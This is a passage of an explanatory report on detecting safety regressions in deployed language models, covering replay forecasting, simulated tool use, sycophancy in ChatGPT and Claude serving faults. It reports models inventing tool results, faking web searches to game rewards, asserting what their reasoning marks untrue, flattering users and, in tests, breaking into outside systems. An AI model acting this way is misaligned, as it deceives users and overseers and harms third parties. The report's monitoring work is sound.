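The difference comes from only 13 changes. Replay predicted the direction of 12 correctly, and Challenging Prompts seven. Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed involved extremist content, where every model passed every prompt, so the set could not predict a direction. Replay got those three right, but on very little evidence. If each replay used about 200,000 conversations, its forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce more extremist content was based on about two flagged answers, compared with one for GPT-5.2. Without those three changes, replay got nine of ten right and Challenging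 Prompts got seven. Replay still looks better, but its true advantage could be much smaller than the headline difference.

Predicting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI reports that its median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 answers.

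| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging unhealthy dependence on the model | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating something that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

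The forecast for invented tool results would have warned OpenAI, before any user was affected, that this failure was about to become three times as common.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat a much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the hypothesis. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favoured the simple forecast, while replay introduced errors even where the model behaved as before. Among the 11 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, replay was closer for eight.

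For monitoring, this failure matters less than how many regressions replay would have caught, because a forecast of "same as last time" can never warn of one. Seven kinds of failure were at least about 1.5 times as common with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2. If OpenAI had set an alarm for any forecast at least 1.5 times GPT-5.2's observed rate, the alarm would have gone off once, correctly, for invented tool results, and missed the other six.

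Comparing a replay with another replay, rather than with the observed rate, gives a somewhat better estimate of the change between models. The actual rate of hateful content was 2.2 times that of GPT-5.2. The forecast was only 1.4 times the rate observed for GPT-5.2, but nearly 1.8 times the rate from a replay of GPT-5.2. The replay system had probably produced too little hateful content for both models, so part of the error cancelled out. For sexual content involving minors, the forecast increase was less than 10% even when two replays were compared, while the actual increase was about 70%.

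### The miss on calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their automated search on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before release.

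Replay could find calculator hacking but predicted its frequency poorly. The rate was 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2, and replay forecast that it would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. It instead rose to 35.2, more than three times the GPT-5.2 rate and about 21 times the forecast.

A forecast can be wrong because the replay system differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the company collected the prefixes. To measure the error from the replay system, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users were the same, so a perfect replay system would have reproduced the real failure rates, apart from chance. To measure the error from changed conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's replayed answers to its own users with its replayed answers to GPT-5.2's users.

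The replay system caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay system, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the system alone therefore caused at least an eightfold error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replayed answers differently from how ChatGPT generates real ones, and say they have since fixed this.

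A company that uses replay should first replay the current model's own conversations through that same model as a null test. If the replayed and real rates of some kind of failure differ by a factor of eight, the company shouldn't trust its forecasts for that kind of failure.

Comparing two replayed versions only partly solves the problem. If the replay system reproduces one in 20 real failures, a rise from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 answers will appear as a rise from 0.5 to 1. The ratio is correct, but detecting the rise takes about 4.7 million answers per version instead of 235,000.

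The second kind of error is smaller but harder to eliminate, because better engineering can't predict what people will ask next month. Failure rates often vary more during one model's time in service than between models, so Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations available. This is good advice for forecasting, but a monitor comparing several versions over a year also needs to keep one set of prefixes fixed.

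### Replaying work that uses tools

Many models now work as *agents*, which run programs, edit files and send requests over the internet. Replaying this work is harder than replaying a chat because the next step depends on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites, which may have changed or disappeared since. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

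Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. When the new model asks to run a command, the simulator writes the response that the real computer might have given. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding product. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 replayed the last step.

On its own, the simulator was unconvincing. They showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated ending to the same session, and the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

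- the original session, so that it could give the same response to the same command and repeat any errors that occurred;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in a sealed-off environment where it could run commands for real;
- a searchable collection of commands and responses from other sessions;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

With all four, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4 also produced misbehaviour at roughly the real rates. This is better evidence than the judge's result, because a stronger judge might still have told the endings apart.

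Simulations need to reproduce errors. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulation in which everything works would make a model look safer than it is. A comment below their online summary suggests that such failures also make models suspect a test, both in real use and in simulations. If so, removing them would make models less suspicious in replay than in real work, which would also distort the results.

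The original session helps the simulator less when a new model takes a very different approach. If the old model fixed a bug in one file and the new one rewrites the whole program, the simulator has to invent more of the responses. Replay is therefore least reliable for the updates that change a model's behaviour most, which are the ones a monitor would most like to check.

### Public conversations for outsiders

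Auditors and researchers can't replay a company's private conversations, but they can use public ones. WildChat is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, when its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models rewrite the last answer in 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

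The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. This is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat conversations were at least two years old and began with much weaker models. The WildChat forecasts were less useful for comparing models. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

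Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and some failures are hard to recognise without it. When the grader saw only the answers, the average error for misaligned behaviour such as deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

An outsider could monitor a deployed model this way by replaying the same WildChat conversations after each update. At the earlier prices, 100,000 answers would cost about $2,000. With that many answers per version, a failure that starts at 10 per 100,000 would have to become nearly three times as common for the outsider to detect the change reliably. A smaller proportional increase is detectable when the failure is more common, so a rate of 200 per 100,000 would have to rise only to about 260.

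The replay would also have to imitate the product, but an auditor working through the API lacks ChatGPT's system prompt and some of its tools. Differences of this kind caused OpenAI's own largest errors. WildChat is also public, so it can end up in training data, as can the probes in a public battery. OpenAI doesn't know whether WildChat would predict the behaviour of other companies' models as accurately as it predicts the behaviour of OpenAI's. Other developers could test this by running the same comparison on their private records and publishing the errors.

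### Failures that replay misses

Old conversations can't contain requests that only a new feature makes possible. If a company lets its chatbot make payments, last month's prefixes won't include any requests to pay someone. Williams and colleagues tested the method only on successive models in one series, and warn that it may not work when a model's abilities change suddenly. Until people have used a new feature for a while, the company has to write tests for it. When it later adds new prefixes, it should run the old and new sets on the same version of the model, as it would with a new battery of tests.

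Replay also tests only one answer at a time. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several turns, but those experiments concerned the average forecast, and some serious failures build up slowly. Suppose a user mentions a delusion, the old model gently disagrees, and the user drops the subject. A new model that would have encouraged the delusion is tested only on its reply to that first mention, and a mildly sympathetic reply might pass. The tester never sees the 20 turns that could have followed, because the real user had moved on. Kirgis and colleagues use a language model to play the user, so their method can follow such a conversation to its end, but the simulated user is less realistic.

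Replay is also unlikely to catch the rarest failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen about once a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily, but a replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing it even once.

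Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which failure is likely, then correcting for their overrepresentation. This could require far fewer replays. Suppose a model fails in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and a simple classifier can pick out the riskiest 1%, which contains nine of those ten failures. The failure rate in that group is 0.9%, so a tester can detect a doubling by replaying about 2,600 of these conversations per version instead of 235,000 chosen at random. But the tester would learn nothing about a new kind of failure among the other 99%, or about requests nobody has made yet.

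## Three regressions that reached users

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of changes that made their deployed models worse. The accounts include what each company measured at the time, so readers can work out which test would have caught each problem.

Only the first case below, an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, was a safety regression. The other two made Claude worse at its work. This section includes them because Anthropic documented their detection in detail, and because a fault that weakened Claude's refusals could have gone unnoticed for the same reasons.

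### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

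The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the *reward signals*, the scores that training teaches a model to maximise. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI initially believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had several sources of evidence about the combined model:

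| Signal | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Safety tests that could block a release | No reason to block; they dealt mostly with malicious users |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Users liked the new version |
| Expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |
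| Feedback after release | A clear problem within two days |

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people used the product, and OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattering users will score well on a test of approval, no matter how many users take part.

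The expert testers did notice the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and prolong the conversation, and that employees set up a chat channel to discuss this. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

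So the failure was partly one of judgement. The experts had only an impression to set against the numbers of those who favoured release, and nobody had decided in advance how much sycophancy would be too much.

Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. It began the full rollback on Monday, three days after the rollout had finished, and completed it in about 24 hours.

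This was quick, but flattery is unusually easy to notice and to mock in public. Users would have been much slower to complain if the model had started giving more help with weapons.

Running a fixed set of conversations that invite flattery on the old and new versions would very probably have caught the regression before release, and the set needn't have been large. OpenAI later built such a test, on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and one of its GPT-5 models scored 0.052. If those scores were the shares of sycophantic answers, about 160 prompts per model would reliably tell the two apart. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

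OpenAI could also have graded a sample of answers from the A/B test for sycophancy. It already had two comparable groups of users, so it only needed to measure a different outcome.

### The version OpenAI went back to

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In March, he had already received a series of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

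The regression therefore seems to have happened in at least two steps, and OpenAI undid only the last one. A monitor with a moving baseline, comparing April's version only with March's, would have counted the rollback as a full recovery. Comparing both with a version from the start of the year could have shown how much of the problem remained.

Passive observation might also have caught the March update, but OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. The reports alone don't show whether a particular update caused any of these cases. If OpenAI had counted such conversations each month and graded the model's answers, it could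 have checked whether the answers were getting worse.

### Claude's faulty servers

In August and September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's servers made some of Claude's answers worse (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

| Fault | Began | Fixed or rolled back | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
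| A wrong setting disturbed the choice of the next token | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| New code exposed a hidden bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared from consideration |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

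Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't easily distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change. Anthropic acknowledged the first fault on 9 September, five weeks after it began, in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), and credited users' detailed reports with helping to isolate it.

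Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. The company blames noisy evaluations and says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a task can succeed despite a bad step. Its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported, which slowed diagnosis. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked random.

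A large fault was easier to recognise. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that an update to its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. The routing fault, which started small, lasted about a month.

### How a small share of bad servers hides a large fault

Anthropic didn't publish failure rates, so this example assumes that an answer fails 5% of the time on a healthy server and 50% of the time on a faulty one. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, the overall failure rate is 0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50%, or 5.36%. Answers from faulty servers fail ten times as often, but they raise the overall rate by only 0.36 percentage points, an effect called *dilution*. A monitor would need about 59,500 probes before the fault and as many after it to detect the change reliably, according to the sample-size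 formula used throughout.

A *server pool* is a group of servers with the same setup. If the monitor tests the faulty pool separately, it has to detect a rise from 5% to 50%, which takes about 12 probes per period by the same formula. The formula slightly underestimates the number of probes needed when samples are this small, and an exact test requires about 17.

The table applies the assumed failure rates to shares that Anthropic reported. The 0.18% is the highest share on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which Amazon's customers use Claude.

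| Share of requests on faulty servers | Overall failure rate | Probes per period, all servers together | Probes per period, faulty pool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 5.08% | 1,150,000 | 17 |
| 0.8% | 5.36% | 59,500 | 17 |
| 16% | 12.2% | 235 | 17 |

Few companies would run 59,500 probes every day, so Anthropic's difficulty in early August is understandable. By 31 August, a few hundred probes on live traffic would probably have been enough to detect the regression, if the true failure rates were close to the assumed ones.

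Testing by pool still helps when the damage is milder. If faulty servers fail 10% of the time instead of 50%, testing their pool alone takes about 430 probes per period, while testing all the servers together takes about 4.7 million.

The tester doesn't know in advance which pool will break, so it has to test all of them. With 50 pools, it also needs a stricter alarm level to keep false alarms rare, but testing them all would still take fewer than 2,000 probes per period under the original assumptions. Deciding what counts as a pool is harder, because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and through several platforms, and a fault can be confined to one combination of chip and platform.

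Outsiders generally can't do this, because they can't choose which server answers them. If 0.8% of requests go to the faulty pool, they would have to send about 2,100 requests to reach it 17 times, and they wouldn't know which 17 answers came from it.

### Cheaper signs of a server fault

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached a faulty server, later messages in it tended to go to the same one. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message misrouted, and some had many, a concentration that an average over all requests does not show.

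Counting failures by conversation would make the fault visible. A conversation with 20 answers would contain at least 10 failures more than half the time on a faulty server, but only about once in 90 million conversations on a healthy one if failures were independent. They aren't, because some people bring much harder tasks than others, so the real difference would be smaller. A sudden increase in very bad conversations would still be a useful warning.

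Because of this stickiness, a tester who sends the whole battery in one long conversation may reach only one server, so each probe should start a new conversation.

Two of the faults had symptoms that a simple program could count without judging the quality of any answer. The routing error sent short requests to servers meant for long ones, so a count of short requests arriving at those servers should have risen on 5 August. A program could also count English answers containing unexpected Thai characters. If one answer in 10,000 had them, a scan of a million answers would find about 100. Nobody would have to read the conversations, so strict privacy rules needn't prevent this. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process.

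The chip software bug was harder to catch. It appeared only with certain models and certain *batch sizes* (the number of requests a server processes together). It could disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools, and the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. A test on a quiet spare server could easily miss such a bug, so the probes have to run on the busy servers that customers use.

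### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's problems in March and April 2026 came from Claude Code rather than from the model or the servers running it. The dates and test results come from Anthropic's 23 April account.

| Change | In effect | Anthropic's tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly worse results, much less waiting |
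| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug that kept clearing it | 26 March to 10 April | No problem found |
| Length limit added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | No regression over several weeks |

Anthropic's tests had detected the effect of the lower reasoning setting, and the company accepted the loss in quality because the high setting sometimes took so long that the product seemed frozen. Customers disagreed with the tradeoff. Anthropic didn't know how much quality they were willing to give up for speed, and a more precise test wouldn't have shown that, though the average may have hidden a larger loss on the hardest tasks.

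The caching bug affected people who returned to a session after more than an hour away. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning so that it can see why it made each change to the code. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user returned, to save time. Instead, the software deleted all but the latest piece at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

An ordinary battery of any size would have missed this bug, because testers rarely leave a session idle for an hour between questions. Human and automated code reviews also missed it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside Anthropic, and finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

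The right test would have given Claude the same long task twice, once with a simulated break and once without. Anthropic could also have tracked how much text its servers reprocessed. Each deletion forced them to reprocess text that they would normally have stored, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A rise in reprocessed text after 26 March would have pointed towards the bug without anyone having to grade an answer.

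The length limit was an instruction to Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in its final reply. Anthropic's first evaluations showed no regression. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic didn't report how small a drop the first set could have detected, so "no regression" may have meant only that there was no large one. If the 3% means three percentage points, from 80% to 77%, an unpaired comparison needs about 2,900 tasks per version. A paired comparison, which runs the same tasks with and without the instruction, needs only about 600 if 5% of tasks newly fail and 2% newly pass. But a larger set wouldn't help if the limit affected none of its tasks, so breadth mattered here too.

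### What outsiders could see

A public tracker was already testing Claude Code. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes how Marginlab ran 50 coding tasks a day in the same command-line program that customers use. With 50 tasks, a change had to reach about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold was 4.8 points with a week's results and 2.3 points with about a month's (1,400 tasks).

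The length limit lasted four days, long enough for the tracker to run about 200 tasks. A true drop of three points would have set off an alarm about one time in seven, so the tracker would probably have missed this regression even though it was testing the right product.

Customers had better evidence in their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (steps in which Claude reads a file, edits one or runs a command). She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it. This was passive observation by an outsider, and it didn't require a grader because a program can check whether Claude read a file before changing it.

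Her other main finding, that Claude was reasoning less, is harder to interpret. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that one recent change had hidden the reasoning from the screen without reducing it. But the lower default and the caching bug did affect reasoning, and InfoQ judged that Laurenzo's reported symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic later identified.

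Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and quickly established that the API was unaffected. At first, neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It credits customers who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible. Fortune (2026) reports that, before publishing the full account, the company had pointed out that its public changelog listed two of its changes. A changelog can help customers date deliberate changes, but it won't list undiscovered bugs.

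### Whether the remedies worked

OpenAI's remedies mainly concerned how it decides whether to release a model. It promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results are good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even minor changes.

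The later models seem much less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a fall from 0.145 to 0.052 on the offline test, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. The model may therefore have partly learned to satisfy the grader, much as April's update had learned to satisfy users. The results from real traffic are stronger evidence. OpenAI graded a random sample of answers in early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. The April test lacked this measurement. OpenAI published only the relative change.

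A sample of single answers can still miss what happens in long conversations. GPT-5 was already in use in August 2025, when it did badly in long conversations about delusions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated those conversations in October and found a reversal. OpenAI's 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model may explain it. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts before the update, and published safety results comparing the updated model with the 15 August version.

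Outside researchers have also found improvements. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, cites a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. In OpenAI's own simulations of long conversations about self-harm, newer models followed the company's policies in about 99% of answers, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

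It is less clear whether OpenAI would now catch a regression of this kind before release. By GPT-5.4, it was tracking how often ChatGPT encouraged unhealthy dependence, but its replay gave no warning before the observed rate more than doubled.

To fix the problems, Anthropic promised in 2025 to develop evaluations that could better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the live system. It also planned tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

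There are some signs that this helped. In January 2026, Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, wrote that Anthropic had introduced a fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. That is much faster than the month the routing error lasted, but Thariq also thanked users for reporting the problem, so they may have caught it before the new evaluations did. In the same online discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, advised a public tracker to run 300 tasks five or ten times a day instead of 50 tasks once.

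How quickly Anthropic ruled out its servers as the cause in spring 2026 is also encouraging. The company doesn't explain how it did so, but continuous tests on the live servers would make such a check possible. Those tests wouldn't catch a bad instruction or a memory bug in Claude Code, which is built on top of the servers.

Anthropic's second set of remedies dealt with that gap. More of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as customers, and the company would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable would reach customers gradually, after longer testing.

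The evidence on these is thin and mixed. InfoQ reports one Reddit user's claim that the length instructions stayed in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user's workaround apparently improved Claude's answers, but it countered several habits at once, so the improvement doesn't show that the instructions were still there. In July 2026 Thariq apologised for a change to how Claude Code asks its users questions. Internal feedback had been good, but Anthropic had neither made the change optional nor listed it in the changelog. The April promise of gradual rollouts covered changes that might reduce Claude's intelligence, and Anthropic may not have thought this change would do so.

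None of these accounts reports how small a regression the improved tests can detect, or how quickly. A company could measure both by sending 0.8% of its test traffic to a deliberately damaged copy of the model, without telling the monitoring team, and timing how long the alarm takes to go off.

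## Setting a monitoring programme: frequency, cost and legal duties

A company with a fixed testing budget has to choose between a few large tests and many small ones. Large tests can detect smaller regressions, but frequent tests find large regressions sooner.

The invented chatbot receives a million dangerous requests in a four-week month and fails on 5% of them. Its operator can afford 40,000 probes a month, and measured the original version precisely enough to ignore any error in the 5%. One monthly test with all 40,000 probes would reliably detect a rise of 0.31 percentage points. Weekly tests with 10,000 probes each would reliably detect a rise of 0.62 points, twice as large.

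To keep the monthly chance of a false alarm at 5%, the operator has to cut each weekly test's false-alarm rate to 1.25%. The smallest rise a weekly test can then reliably detect is 0.74 points.

The operator can compare schedules by the harm a regression does before anyone notices it:

extra unsafe answers = dangerous requests per week × rise in failure rate × weeks until detection

If a regression starts at a random time, the first test that could detect it comes, on average, after half the interval between tests. Each test that misses it adds another full interval to the delay. The table compares a large regression, from 5% to 15%, with a small one, from 5% to 5.3%.

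| Schedule | Large: average delay | Large: extra unsafe answers | Small: average delay | Small: extra unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 probes once a month | 2 weeks | 50,000 | 3.1 weeks | 2,300 |
| 10,000 probes a week, each test judged alone | 3.5 days | 12,500 | 6.8 weeks | 5,100 |
| About 1,430 probes a day, with running totals | half a day | 1,800 | 4.3 weeks | 3,300 |

Compared with the monthly test, weekly tests prevent 37,500 unsafe answers when the regression is large but allow about 2,700 more when it is small. The monthly test is therefore better only if small regressions are at least 14 times as common as large ones.

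The daily schedule seems the best default, because it finds large regressions fastest and is only about a week slower than the monthly test on small ones. It uses two CUSUM totals, one designed for each size of regression, and the same overall rate of false alarms as the other schedules. (The alarm levels are lower than in the earlier CUSUM table, which used a guaranteed but very cautious limit. The operator would have to set these by simulation.)

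Reducing the number of people exposed can help more than testing faster. If only 1% of users get a new version in its first week, a ten-point rise causes at most 250 extra unsafe answers that week instead of 25,000. OpenAI limited exposure to a model designed to work for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

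### What testing and watching cost

The table shows the cost of the 40,000 probes at $40 per million output tokens, the Claude Fable 5.2 price used earlier. Input tokens are assumed to cost a fifth as much, and the grader is assumed to cost the same as the model.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 tokens each | $64 |
| Answers | 500 tokens each | $800 |
| Grading | 1,000 tokens read and 100 written per answer | $480 |
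| Human checks | 500 answers, three minutes each, at $60 an hour | $1,500 |
| Total | | $2,844 |

This comes to about $37,000 a year, more than half of which pays people to check just over 1% of the answers. Those 500 checks could reveal a badly wrong grader, but not a 0.3-point shift in its strictness. Rescoring 10,000 stored answers with the current grader is a much more sensitive check and costs $120.

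Tests of agents cost far more. A task in which an agent writes 50,000 tokens costs $2, compared with 2 cents for a short answer, before counting the files the agent reads. The $800 that buys 40,000 short answers would then buy 400 tasks, enough to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 8.3% but not a much smaller one. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST also said that long agent tasks strain monitoring budgets.

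Real conversations cost nothing to generate, but studying them can cost more than sending probes. Here is a rough monthly budget for 235,000 conversations, the number needed to detect a doubling from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000 with a perfect grader:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 3,000 tokens per conversation | under $1 |
| Grading | Same prices as above | $6,600 |
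| Human review of flagged conversations | About 260, ten minutes each, at $60 an hour | $2,600 |
| Privacy review | 20 hours at $150 an hour | $3,000 |
| Total | | about $12,200 |

The hours and wages are guesses, and a cheaper grader could cut the largest expense substantially. Privacy can also be a legal barrier. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, a company may need users' consent to share activity logs, and its promises to business customers may forbid sharing them at all.

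A company can save money by searching transcripts in two stages. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own tests and training, for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. If the transcripts averaged 5,000 tokens, having Claude read all of them would cost about $19 million at the prices above, compared with about $370,000 for only the flagged ones.

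But a cheap search can miss incidents. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. The company noticed the omission in August 2026 while gathering material for an outside reviewer, and found a fourth incident, from January.

### The case against heavy re-testing

A small business could reasonably decide that frequent testing isn't worth the money. If its chatbot receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month, a ten-point rise in the rate of unsafe answers means only 100 more of them a month. It could send 200 probes a month for about $4, excluding grading, and reliably detect a rise of about five points. For a service that receives a million dangerous requests, spending $37,000 a year on testing is small compared with the harm a single undetected regression could do.

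A more serious objection is that companies will learn to pass the tests without making their models safer. Workshop participants raised this with Rao and colleagues, citing *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. If a company compares ten equally safe candidate updates on 10,000 probes each and releases the one with the lowest failure rate, that update will look about a third of a percentage point safer than it is, because the company has picked the luckiest result. The company can correct this by testing the chosen update on new probes. The people who run those probes should also keep them secret from the people who train the model.

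Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises companies not to rely on refusal rates alone. A model that refused every conversation about suicide would get an excellent refusal score while failing people who needed help. Anthropic also recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests, and testing longer conversations because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually.

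Testing can also cause harm directly. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude models taking cybersecurity tests had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. The models were running without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on released versions, as is normal in such tests. Ryan reports that the company has since hardened its test environments and temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access.

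These are good reasons to run dangerous agent tests less often and in better-sealed environments, but not to cut back on short text probes, which give a model no tools it could use to attack anyone.

### Matching the method to the failure

No single method covers every kind of failure, so a programme has to split its money between several.

| Kind of failure | Start with | Then add | What could still go unnoticed |
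|---|---|---|---|
| Common and already known | A fixed battery every day, with running totals | A graded sample of real answers | Small rises, for several weeks |
| Rare and already known | Records of real use, with a second check of flagged answers | Replay of the riskiest conversations | Failures the grader doesn't recognise |
| Unknown | Automated search of real conversations | Complaints, and comparison of old and new answers | Rare failures that nobody reports |
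| Confined to some users | Separate probes for each product, language and group of servers | Failure counts by conversation | Groups that nobody thought to separate |
| Hidden from tests | Replay of recent conversations | A/B tests and direct checks of finished work | Failures that the model also conceals in real use |

If the failure rate rises from 5% to 15% for one user in 50, the overall rate rises by only 0.2 points, which is too little for even the monthly test to detect reliably. The operator could instead divide its 40,000 probes equally among 50 groups, giving each group 800. With a stricter alarm level to allow for 50 comparisons, it could then reliably detect a rise of about 3.4 points in any group.

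It would lose most of its ability to detect a small rise within any one group, but it could still combine the results from all groups to look for a small rise affecting everyone. This only works if the probes can reproduce what makes each group different, such as its language or the product it uses.

### When to test early, and what to do after an alarm

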